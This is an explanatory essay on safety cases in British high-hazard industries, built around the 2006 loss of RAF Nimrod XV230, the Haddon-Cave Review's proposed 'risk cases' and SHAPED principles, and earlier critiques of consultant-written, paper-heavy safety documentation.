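# Risk cases and the SHAPED principles in the Nimrod Review

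## Safety cases and how British military aircraft came to need them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain the operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft must all have one. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, spent nearly two years investigating the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, but in October 2009 he proposed that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) abandon the name "safety case" and much of the paperwork. Ministers had also asked him to examine how safety cases are compiled in civilian and military practice, according to the terms of reference reproduced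 in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), recommended that the MOD call these arguments "risk cases" and write them in-house instead of buying them from contractors. It said they should be Succinct, Home-grown, Accessible, Proportionate, Easy to understand and Document-lite (SHAPED). That December the MOD accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but refused the new name, according to the slides in UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

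People still argue over the proposal, partly because nobody has shown how effective safety cases are in any form. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) looked for research on whether spending money and effort on a safety case improves safety more than spending them elsewhere. They judged the evidence "poor", since it consisted of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of successful projects that amount to detailed anecdotes. They add, fairly, that engineers have not measured the effect of most other safety activities either. Meanwhile, more industries are adopting safety cases, and researchers have drafted argument templates for systems built with machine learning.

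### The argument and the report about it

The MOD defines a safety case in Defence Standard 00-56, its standard on safety management. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry's online ASEMS guidance, quotes the definition as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a particular application and environment. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, misquoted "comprehensible" as "comprehensive". The standard's actual wording supports his argument better. He complained that military safety cases had grown too long and obscure for anyone to follow, and an author who aims to be comprehensive can keep adding pages without end.

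The words about application and environment limit what a safety case can prove. A sound case for patrolling the North Atlantic does not show that an aircraft is safe to fly over a desert or refuel in flight, since each change of use may bring hazards the case does not cover. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* takes this point from Tim Kelly, a University of York researcher whose 1998 thesis shaped much of the field. Kelly held that nobody can argue for safety without stating the context of use. The Authority, which regulates British military air safety, also offers five questions that a case has to answer: what the system is and how people will use it, what could go wrong, how bad that could be, what anyone has done or can do about it, and what happens if it goes wrong anyway.

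A safety case report differs from the safety case itself, and engineers confuse the two often enough that Habli and his colleagues list the confusion among the method's known weaknesses. The safety case is the whole argument and everything that supports it, including test results, design documents, analyses and training records. For a complex system, this is far too much material to fit in one binder. The report summarises the case at one point in time and tells the reader where to find the evidence. An aircraft project may issue one report before test flights, another before the aircraft enters service, and a further one after an accident or a major modification. People who sign a report are therefore approving a summary, and if they have not checked the material behind it, nobody may have examined the case at all.

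### Claims, evidence and the hazard log

A hazard log is the running record of an aircraft's identified hazards. Each entry gives an assessment of the risk (how likely the event is and how severe it would be), the controls that reduce it, and a status. For a cargo door that might open in flight, the controls might be a mechanical lock and a warning light in the cockpit. The entry stays open until someone has shown that the controls work well enough. In the Nimrod's log, the entry for the fire hazard from a hot-air duct, Hazard H73, was "Open" and "Unclassified" when the contractor handed over its work.

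Closing the cargo-door entry requires a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim is that the risk of the door opening in flight is acceptably low. The evidence might consist of test results for the lock, a wiring analysis of the warning light and inspection records. The argument connecting them is that the door can open only if the lock fails and the crew also miss the warning, that the two safeguards share no parts, and that inspections catch a worn lock before it fails. Suppose the lock turns out to be electrical and draws power from the same circuit as the light. The test results would still be true, but the claim would lose its support because one electrical fault could disable both safeguards. An engineer who had only the test reports would have no particular reason to notice this.

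The Military Aviation Authority adopts Kelly's summary that argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without argument is unexplained. It compares the safety case to a lawyer's case in court, an analogy it owes in part to Haddon-Cave. The difference is that the aircraft is not presumed safe, so its operator has to prove that it is.

Kelly and John McDermid developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format for such arguments, at York in the 1990s. The top of the diagram states a goal, for example that the transport aircraft is acceptably safe for carrying freight between prepared runways. Below it is a strategy for supporting the goal, such as treating each entry in the hazard log in turn. This gives one sub-goal for each hazard, including the cargo door, and the author keeps dividing until every branch ends in an item of evidence, called a solution. Readers can quickly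 spot an unfinished branch because it has no solution at the end. The firm Adelard developed a similar format called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Both formats begin from the conclusion, and Haddon-Cave warned in 2017 that an author who starts from the goal that a system is safe may let the desired answer drive the logic. He also recalled GSN drawings that were yards long.

### How safe is safe enough

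No aircraft is free of risk, so "safe" in the definition needs a threshold. British practice supplies one in the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP: the operator must go on reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test is older than safety cases. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, that an employer may leave a risk in place only where the cost of removing it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The operator must therefore adopt a safety measure unless

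*C* > *D* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *T* × *H*

where *C* is the cost of the measure, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of the accident without and with it, *T* is the number of years the system will stay in use, *H* is the harm of one accident expressed in money, and *D* is the disproportion factor, a number greater than 1. Everything to the right of *D* is the expected harm that the measure averts. An ordinary cost-benefit test would set *D* at 1, and the higher value tilts the decision towards safety.

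Suppose, using invented numbers, that a second lock on the cargo door would cut the yearly chance of a fatal accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, that an accident would kill ten people, and that the analyst values each death averted at £2 million. Over twenty years the lock would avert expected harm worth £36,000. If *D* is 3, the operator must pay up to £108,000, so a lock costing £100,000 is compulsory. If *D* is 2, the limit falls to £72,000 and the operator may refuse it. The law fixes no value for *D*. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson 2002), a seminar paper by an official in Australia's offshore safety administration, gives only the general principle that the greater the risk, the more an employer can reasonably be expected to spend.

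The remaining service life, *T*, matters especially for old aircraft. With five years left, the same lock averts only £9,000 of expected harm, so the operator need not fit it even at a factor of 3. This is sensible if the aircraft retires on time. If the retirement date keeps moving, as the Nimrod's did, a series of decisions that each looked reasonable can leave a fleet flying for decades without a measure that one honest estimate of its service life at the start would have required.

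A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still be too high to accept, so MOD policy is that risks should be both ALARP and tolerable. McDermid and Kelly took the more practical view, which Haddon-Cave shared, that the main purpose of the principle is to direct money and attention to the most serious risks first. Haddon-Cave later based his definition of a risk case on ALARP.

### From nuclear licences to Piper Alpha

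The nuclear industry wrote the earliest safety cases in the 1950s. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. Most other workplaces followed detailed rules. Wilkinson cites the Power Press Regulations of 1965, under which nobody could use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Many people credited these regulations, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone researched the causes in detail. But lawmakers wrote such rules after accidents, one industry at a time, and could not keep up with new technology.

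In 1970 the government appointed Lord Robens to review the whole system of workplace safety, and his committee's work led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Act set goals and let employers decide how to meet them, on the principle that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it. It did not require safety cases, but employers who no longer had a list of rules to follow needed another way to show that their precautions were enough, and a safety case was a natural way to do so. Also in 1974, an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough killed 28 people. The expert committee set up afterwards, and a European directive that followed the 1976 chemical release at Seveso in Italy, led to regulations in 1984 that required manufacturers with major hazards to write safety reports on their own sites.

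These arrangements had not covered offshore oil. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases for the industry in his 1990 report. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, published by the government's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 1995, describes the regulations as putting some of his principal recommendations into effect. Safety cases existed before Piper Alpha, but the disaster became the best-known justification for them.

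Cullen described the safety case as "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". The demonstration is to the operator itself because complying with a rule shows a company only that it has satisfied the rule, which may not fit its own platform. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) gives an example of a regulation that seemed sensible but was counter-productive, because operators would have done much better to concentrate the available water where it mattered. The operator runs the plant every day and knows it better than a visiting inspector. Cullen therefore wanted the people whom a failure would directly affect to organise safety, with the regulator as a critic in a continuing dialogue. On this view, most of a safety case's value comes from the work of preparing it, so a company that pays someone else to do that work loses most of the benefit.

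Wilkinson gives evidence that preparing for safety cases could lead operators to make changes. One offshore operator, anticipating the new regulations, built a separate accommodation platform at the end of a 70-metre bridge, a length it chose by calculating the effects of a pipe failure on the main complex. Another found, while writing its case, long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million fixing this. Wilkinson advocates the method and these are selected successes, but he also reports that inspectors found well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases made conditions look better than they were. Zotov makes the stronger claim that the recurring major accidents in the North Sea stopped once the regime came in, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from everything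 else that changed offshore after 167 deaths.

### The requirement of September 2002

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft and other military platforms, according to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The people preparing the safety cases were meant to identify, assess and mitigate potentially catastrophic hazards before an accident happened. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's commentary on the Nimrod findings, also dates the military regime from 2002 and contrasts it with the longer experience of other high-hazard industries.

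Airlines do not need a single safety case of this kind. The manufacturer makes the safety argument for the design, the maintenance organisation for the upkeep and the airline for the operation. The Military Aviation Authority says this works because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting. Armed forces fly the same aircraft on very different tasks, some of them inherently dangerous, and sometimes under fire. The Authority concludes that one argument has to cover the machine, the people and the environment together.

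Engineers can begin the safety case for a new aircraft while the design is on paper and moving a pipe is still easy. That was no longer possible for XV230, the first Nimrod to join the RAF, which entered service on 2 October 1969 and had been flying for almost 33 years when the regulations arrived. For an aircraft already in service, engineers can try to reconstruct the argument its designers would have written by searching old design and compliance records, or they can start from the aircraft as crews now fly and maintain it and ask what could kill them. McDermid and Kelly considered the reconstruction counter-productive, and Haddon-Cave agreed.

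Long service can also lead people to treat survival as proof of safety. Current MOD guidance on equipment without a safety case still contains the expectation that the majority of its hazards, "and most likely all", should already have been identified and controlled, although it also calls for a review of the likely risks against accident and defect records. A clean record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. A fault that destroys one aircraft in a fleet every fifty years on average has about a 55 per cent chance of destroying none in thirty years. The Nimrod had been flying for about thirty years when engineers drew up its safety case, which BAE Systems had started in 2001, before the regulations required it.

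## The Nimrod safety case, 2001 to 2005

The year after work on that safety case ended, one of the hazards it listed destroyed Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft refuelled in the air from an RAF TriStar tanker and turned towards the area of Afghanistan it was to survey. The crew then received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor, and smoke entered the cabin. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, declared a MAYDAY, turned towards Kandahar and began to descend. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, according to Aerossurance, and soon after, a Harrier pilot several thousand feet above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people aboard died.

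Accounts differ on how soon after refuelling the trouble began. Aerossurance puts the first warnings eleven minutes after. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, a software certification report that uses the accident as an example, put the fire at 90 seconds after. In *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a 2013 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave counted six minutes from the first warning to the explosion at about 3,000 feet. The crew could do nothing about the fire in that time because, as Haddon-Cave told nuclear engineers in 2017, nobody could reach the burning area in flight and it had no automatic suppression.

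### How fuel reached a hot duct

The RAF's Board of Inquiry consisted of a wing commander and two squadron leaders from the Nimrod headquarters at RAF Kinloss. The *Military Aircraft Accident Summary XV230* (2025) reports that they could not visit the crash site because of the fighting, so they worked from interviews and what the first troops on the scene had collected. The troops had recovered the accident data recorder and a badly damaged section of the mission tape. Most of the wreckage later disappeared. After seven months the Board concluded that fuel had escaped at around the end of refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment beside a fuel tank on the starboard side. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and the United States Air Force Safety Center confirmed the Board's main conclusions.

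A dry bay is a space that should contain no loose fuel. This one contained a tangle of fuel pipes with nine couplings, the joints between lengths of pipe, each with a rubber-like seal. A duct beside them carried air at up to 470°C. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969 as a cross-feed, to carry hot air between engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added the Supplementary Conditioning Pack (SCP), a cooling unit that took its air from the same duct. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling, which created a new way for fuel to escape. Nobody had designated the bay a fire zone or protected it as one. In a passage that Shankar and colleagues reproduce, Haddon-Cave wrote that it would be extremely unusual to put an exposed source of ignition next to a potential source of fuel without doing so.

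Haddon-Cave ranked three possible sources of the fuel. The most likely was an overflow during refuelling, when a pressure-release valve on the No. 1 tank let out fuel, some of which collected in the bay. The second was a leaking coupling. The third, much less likely, was a failure of the duct itself, which could have let out hot air that damaged a fuel seal. He had no doubt about the ignition source.

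### Who made the safety case and who signed it

The Nimrod Integrated Project Team (IPT), the MOD team that supported the fleet, commissioned the safety case and contracted most of the work to BAE Systems. BAE had inherited the Nimrod design from Hawker Siddeley and British Aerospace, so it knew the aircraft better than any other contractor, but a thorough analysis would also have found fault with its predecessors' work. QinetiQ, a defence research company that had grown out of the MOD's laboratories, served as independent adviser. The work cost £400,000 in total.

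BAE Systems carried out Phases 1 and 2, in which its engineers were to identify the hazards, assess them and show how the existing controls reduced them. The IPT carried out the third phase, deciding what to do about the hazards that BAE Systems had not resolved. According to Parallel Project Training's copy of the Review's executive summary, the company left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". A hazard could be in both groups, as the fire hazard from the duct (H73) was, so between 40 and 70 per cent still needed work. For many of these, the company only vaguely recommended further work.

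BAE Systems presented its results at handover meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that its representatives gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved. The customer, the IPT, had the reports, but nobody on the team read them carefully. It had given the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and then signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The Independent quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that QinetiQ never clarified its role as the MOD's independent "conscience". Each party could feel reassured by the involvement of the other two, although only BAE Systems had done any analysis by then.

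Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the IPT, told the coroner's inquest in 2008 that a meeting in August 2004 had graded the possibility of an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. The IPT then classified the fire hazard, H73, as "Tolerable". That classification depended almost entirely on the "improbable" grading, because a fire that would kill everyone aboard can be tolerable only if it is extremely unlikely.

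In November 2004, after that meeting, the SCP duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The third phase ran into 2005, so the IPT could still have reopened the entry for a hazard involving the same duct. A safety case is supposed to change when new information about the aircraft emerges, and the rupture happened before this one was finished.

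*The Nimrod Review* partly explains why the IPT paid so little attention to the safety case. Its thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, describes a logistics organisation under orders to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. The IPT had to deliver its share of the savings while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan and keeping the old aircraft flying past their planned retirement, because their replacement, the MRA4, was late. Baber, the team leader, said he felt "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed the tier of senior officers above him in the chain of airworthiness responsibility. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the personal failures of Baber and Wing Commander Michael Eagles, but did not think they excused them. He also acknowledged that the MOD had clearly defined the purpose of a safety case but had given limited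 practical guidance on how to construct one.

### The errors about the dry bay

Several things have to go wrong before fuel in a dry bay destroys an aircraft, and an analyst can write the chain as a product:

*F* = *L* × *h* × *b* × *u*

Here *F* is the number of uncontrolled fires per flying hour, *L* is the number of fuel leaks into the bay per flying hour, *h* is the share of flying time during which the duct is hot, *b* is the chance that leaking fuel reaches bare hot metal, and *u* is the chance that nobody detects the fire and puts it out in time. The formula simplifies the engineering only by treating the terms as independent. It makes the errors in the safety case easier to follow, because the analysts underestimated all four terms.

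The entry on the cross-feed duct illustrates the *h* in SHAPED, "home-grown". The analysts recorded that the duct held hot air only while the crew started an engine. That may once have been accurate, but the cooling unit added in about 1979 drew on the same duct in flight. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave said fuel was at risk of meeting hot pipes "at any time". A pilot or flight engineer who operated the system could have corrected the entry in one conversation. An anonymous contributor to the forum thread *Nimrod Information* claims that the man who drafted the safety case saw the danger of putting fuel pipes beside a hot duct but, "as a non-operator", believed the pipes were cold in the air. The post may be unreliable, but the mistake it describes matches the one in the safety case.

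Anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft could also have corrected *u*. The analysts counted fire detection and suppression among the bay's safeguards, but the bay had neither. XV230's first warnings came from the bomb bay and from under the floor. According to a news report copied by News Sniffer, the fire set off those alarms through sensitive wiring. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* reports that Graham Knight, whose son died on XV230, claimed BAE Systems had recommended fitting fire detection to the fleet two years before the accident. If he was right, one part of the company was proposing to install such equipment at about the time another part was finishing a safety case that relied on it. However, his claim does not specify this bay, and Defense Industry Daily gives no other evidence for it.

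For *b*, the analysts assumed that the insulation around the duct was intact. The MOD's announcement of the Board's findings, republished by wired-gov (2007), describes a gap between two types of insulation, where fuel could touch the metal. Shankar and colleagues blame frayed or inadequate insulation. Better maintenance fixes fraying but not a gap in the design. A maintainer who had worked in the bay was better placed to notice either problem than an analyst working from a drawing.

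Estimating the leak rate, *L*, required both maintainers and somebody able to use their records. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) reports that fuel-system leaks rose sevenfold, from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 per thousand in 2000. The whole system had more than 400 couplings. If every leak came from a coupling and all couplings leaked equally often, the nine in the starboard bay would have accounted for about 2 per cent of the leaks, or roughly 79 in a million flying hours. If "improbable" meant one leak in a million flying hours, as safety engineers often use the word, the estimated rate was about 80 times higher. A fleet flying, say, 10,000 hours a year would have had one leak into the bay about every fifteen months, rather than one every century.

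This estimate is rough and probably too high, because some of the leaks came from parts of the fuel system other than couplings. If only a quarter came from couplings, the gap would still be about twentyfold. Rates per coupling, per bay and per aircraft can also differ by a factor of several hundred, so a reader who sees only the word "improbable" cannot tell whether the analyst used the right unit.

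Maintainers knew that the aircraft leaked. Wing Commander Bromehead, who ran a team of Nimrod engineers at Kinloss, told the inquest that his engineers did not fix every leak but dealt with them according to severity and kept them within prescribed limits. Sergeant Andrew Whitmore, a Nimrod engineer, testified to a "quite shocking" level of corrosion in couplings, some of which he had to saw off because they would not unscrew. Engineers could not tell from individual repairs whether leaks were increasing across the fleet. That required yearly totals, and *The Nimrod Review* criticises the MOD for not monitoring the trend.

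SPE describes a prevailing belief in the military that leaks were to some extent inevitable and that safety depended on eliminating sources of ignition, which made the leaks look less alarming. This policy is defensible, but anyone who relied on it had to be sure about every hot surface near a fuel pipe. The analysts were wrong about how often this duct was hot, how well its insulation covered it and what would happen if it started a fire.

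Because the terms are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst believes the duct is hot for 1 per cent of the flight, that leaking fuel reaches bare metal one time in a hundred, and that the suppression system fails one time in ten. If the true values are 100 per cent, one time in ten, and always, the analyst has understated the danger by a factor of 10,000. If the estimated leak rate is also too low by a factor of 80, the total error is a factor of 800,000. An intolerable hazard can therefore be classed as negligible even though no single estimate looks absurd.

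Finally, the analysts missed the overflow during air-to-air refuelling, which Haddon-Cave considered the most likely source of the fuel. Crews and maintainers would have found this harder to catch, because the fuel escaped through a valve on another tank, outside the crew's view, and its route into the bay was not obvious. Haddon-Cave reached his conclusion using evidence that was not available to the Board or the agencies that checked its work. To find the overflow beforehand, an analyst would have had to ask how the refuelling equipment affected pressures elsewhere in the fuel system and trace where the escaping fuel would go.

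An analyst did not need to find the source of the leak to prevent the accident. Shankar and colleagues point out that the safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition should not meet outside the combustion chamber. An engineer who started from that requirement would have objected to an exposed hot duct in a bay full of fuel pipes, wherever the next leak might come from. Insulating the duct properly or shutting it off in flight would have protected the aircraft against all three sources that Haddon-Cave ranked. This is the best support for his claim that a competent safety case would have saved XV230. The claim still assumes that the IPT would have acted on the finding, and the IPT's treatment of the XV227 rupture gives some reason to doubt that.

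### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to the assumption, shared by almost everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. An engineer who is already sure the aircraft is safe sees an open hazard as an unfinished form, and has no particular reason to ask whether a fire extinguisher exists or to read the contractor's report before signing it.

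The Nimrod's 30 safe years were even weaker evidence of safety than most clean records, because for most of that time the aircraft had fewer modifications, leaked less and did easier work. By 2004 the RAF had about 35 years' experience of the cross-feed duct but only about 25 of the cooling unit and 15 of the permanent refuelling equipment. The leak rate had risen sevenfold in two decades. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave listed a heavier pace of operations over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq among the causes of the accident.

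According to FlightGlobal, the Board's report revealed that the threat of fire from the MR2's frequent leaks had been identified in the mid-1980s but was later underestimated or forgotten. In 1998 an RAF review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to sustain its historical level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Officials at a meeting that September dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave heard many of the same complaints from the rank and file at Kinloss ten years later.

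The same attitude can spoil a safety document in any trade. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod case with the food-safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of illness. Inspectors did not spot the plan's untrue statements or its physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled. A cook with a thermometer could have disproved the cooling times, much as a flight engineer could have disproved the claim about the duct.

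### What those responsible said

On the day the report was published, BAE Systems said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would try to learn from it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Haddon-Cave had called BAE Systems "a company in denial" throughout his review (News Sniffer, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*).

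BAE Systems was right that nobody can prove where the fuel came from, since most of the wreckage was missing. But this barely helps its defence of the safety case. Fuel from any of the three possible sources would have reached the same bay beside the same duct, and the company's engineers had left that hazard open and unclassified.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* contains a fuller apology. The company that issued it, almost certainly BAE Systems, acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures during the Nimrod safety work of 2001 to 2004, and said, "We accept full responsibility for these failings and apologise unreservedly for them." The admission does not mention the misleading impression that Haddon-Cave said the company's managers gave at the handover meetings.

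The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, accepted the findings and apologised to MPs for the mistakes. Baber had earlier told the inquest that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", according to Army Technology. He conceded that mistakes in the hazard assessment had kept his team from identifying it, and said they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew by the inquest.

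## Complaints about consultant-written safety cases, 2001 to 2009

Most of the faults in the Nimrod safety case had already turned up on the railways. On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit a First Great Western express, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into the crash. He published the second part of his report on 20 September 2001, and the government accepted all 74 recommendations immediately, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. BAE Systems started on the Nimrod safety case that year and the military regulations followed a year later, so the MOD had Cullen's evidence in time to use it.

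### Evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry

Train companies already needed safety cases, so Cullen could question people who had written, inspected and audited them. Haddon-Cave quoted their evidence at length in his 2017 speech to nuclear engineers. Mr Brown, then Assistant Chief Inspector of Railways, told Cullen he knew from personal experience that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". He said the process would not work unless a company did it in-house and involved everyone. He also thought the use of consultants explained why safety messages failed to reach all levels of staff, since companies were producing documents that people did not find accessible, understandable or helpful.

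Entec, a consultancy that Cullen had commissioned, explained that employees who help to produce a safety case feel that they own it, which can make them more committed to its arguments than employees who are merely told about it. A driver who has explained why a signal is hard to see, and who knows that the safety case relies on briefing drivers about it, will notice if the briefing never happens. Senior executives told the inquiry that the value of their employees' contributions had surprised them. Their testimony is perhaps better evidence than Brown's verdict, because the executives had expected otherwise.

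Cullen considered auditing vital, but witnesses described audits that were too shallow to find much. Major Holden, a former railway inspector turned safety consultant, complained that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. In the signal example, an auditor following the paper trail confirms that someone signed the briefing record. A better auditor asks the drivers whether they had the briefing and what they remember. Neither asks whether a briefing is enough, or whether the company should move the signal. Holden said that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A company with a bad safety case could therefore pass its audit every year by following it.

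Cullen added that safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. He thought the main document need only point to the methods used and to where a reader could find the details.

All of this is testimony from experienced people, which Haddon-Cave chose because it supported him, and none of it compares consultant-written cases with in-house ones. But the witnesses were describing a different industry several years before he began work, so his complaints are harder to dismiss as a reaction to one terrible accident. Risktec, itself a safety consultancy, accepted that industries with a longer history of safety cases had struggled with similar problems.

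In the 1990s, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid had already reported in *Safety Case Development* that safety cases were becoming longer, more complex and more expensive to produce. They gave two causes, neither of which depends on who writes the document: engineers were building more complex and more highly integrated systems, and certification standards were requiring more analysis.

### Kelly's seven traps

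Tim Kelly published *Are Safety Cases Working?* in 2008, two years after the loss of XV230 and a year before Haddon-Cave reported. He described seven traps, which Haddon-Cave summarised in his speech. Kelly had spent his career promoting safety cases, so he had little reason to exaggerate their faults.

In an "apologetic safety case", the author starts with a finished design that does not quite work. Redesign would cost too much or cause a political row, so the author explains why the fault does not matter: "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". If the warning light for the cargo door fails in cold weather, for example, the author might write that a crew member looks at the door before take-off, which is true but does not help if the door opens an hour later. Some such explanations are sound, since the ALARP principle does not require an operator to fix every fault. The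 danger is that managers have already decided against a redesign before the author looks for a reason.

Kelly called the "document-centric view" the biggest trap. A project has a deadline for delivering its safety case report. Any manager can see whether the report has arrived, but judging its argument takes much more effort, so the team works towards delivery. The project can then spend a great deal of money on a document that makes nobody safer. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety".

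The "approximation to the truth" leaves out the rough edges. A GSN diagram might contain the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log for proof. Suppose the log has 100 entries, of which 93 have strong controls and seven rely on a procedure that crews find hard to follow. The claim describes all 100 in the same words. It also covers only "identified" hazards, not any the analysts missed. Cullen advised keeping the main document short and pointing to the details, but a pointer can hide weaknesses like these seven. To avoid this in a short document, an author would have to put the seven weak controls in the main text and leave the 93 strong ones in the log.

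"Prescriptive" safety cases have become routine. The author copies the structure of the last one and fills it with detail, which looks convincing but may not form an argument. A standard template can miss hazards that its author did not foresee, as could the detailed safety rules that Britain moved away from in the 1970s.

"Shelf-ware" is a safety case "so inaccessible or unapproachable that we are happy never to refer to it again". Each modification, new task or year of wear makes the aircraft less like the one the document describes, and nobody notices because nobody opens the document.

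Kelly also complained of an "imbalance of skills". A good safety case needs someone to build the argument and someone else to challenge its assumptions, and too often nobody on the project can do the latter. Authors have usually answered every objection they thought of, so they need a critic to find others. But appointing a critic does not ensure that the argument is challenged. On the Nimrod safety case, QinetiQ's representative signed off reports he had not read.

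The last trap is the "illusion of pictures". Large, coloured, hyperlinked diagrams dazzle both the people who read them and those who draw them. A reader can see from a GSN diagram that every branch ends in evidence, but not whether the evidence is good enough. For the cargo door whose lock and warning light shared an electrical circuit, test results would appear under each safeguard and the diagram would look complete. Kelly, one of the notation's inventors, warned that nobody can judge an argument by counting its boxes.

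An in-house team with a fixed design, a deadline and a template can also fall into any of these traps. Kelly's list therefore supports Haddon-Cave's description of bad safety cases better than it supports his view that outsourcing produced them.

### Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings

*The Nimrod Review* lists twelve shortcomings in military safety cases generally and suggests that outside authors are among the main causes.

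Four of the twelve complaints concern what the consultants could know. Project teams routinely gave the work to consultants who had little practical knowledge of operating or maintaining the aircraft and might never have visited one. The people who had that knowledge contributed little or nothing. For older aircraft, the consultants often did no more than search through decades of design and compliance records, which Haddon-Cave called archaeology. Those records described the aircraft as designed and did not show corrosion, so consultants working from an office ignored deterioration and the other effects of age.

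In his comments on the Board of Inquiry's report, Air Chief Marshal Sir Clive Loader, the head of Air Command, wrote that any review of the Nimrod safety case must involve air and ground crews. He said they know most about how the aircraft is flown and have "the greatest personal interest" in its safety. Operators at Kinloss had not known that the original safety case existed.

Four more shortcomings resulted, at least partly, from what the customer was paying for. Haddon-Cave said that the documents were too long and repetitive, often for "invoice justification" and to give them a "thud factor". He reported that the consultants called the paperwork "bumpf". The language was obscure, and the cost was out of proportion to the risks or modifications. The authors also gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Haddon-Cave did not attribute that fault to payment, but the connection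 is plausible, because a firm that charges for completing log entries earns as much from a trivial hazard as from a fatal one.

Authors assumed that an aircraft was safe and argued for that conclusion instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so their safety cases became self-fulfilling prophecies. Many also wrote purely for compliance, in a format so mechanical that secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared some of the cases. These compliance-driven cases tended to supply the answer that the customer or designer wanted.

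Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction from GSN. It starts with an accident, such as a fire in a dry bay, and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it. Haddon-Cave confused the two in 2017, when he described the goal of "fault-tree analysis" as proving a system fault-free, but comparing them helps his argument. An analyst who starts from the fire has to look for fuel and something hot enough to light it, while one who starts from the claim that the aircraft is safe only has to find enough evidence to fill the branches.

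The remaining two shortcomings concern what happened after delivery. Safety cases sat on shelves or in databases that front-line staff could not easily reach, and auditors checked how the team had produced the case but neglected its content. An error could therefore persist indefinitely, because the people who would have recognised it could not easily get at the document, and the auditors who could were not looking for errors of that kind. The IPT accepted the Nimrod case during a PowerPoint presentation. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists "PowerPoint engineering" among the things that went wrong.

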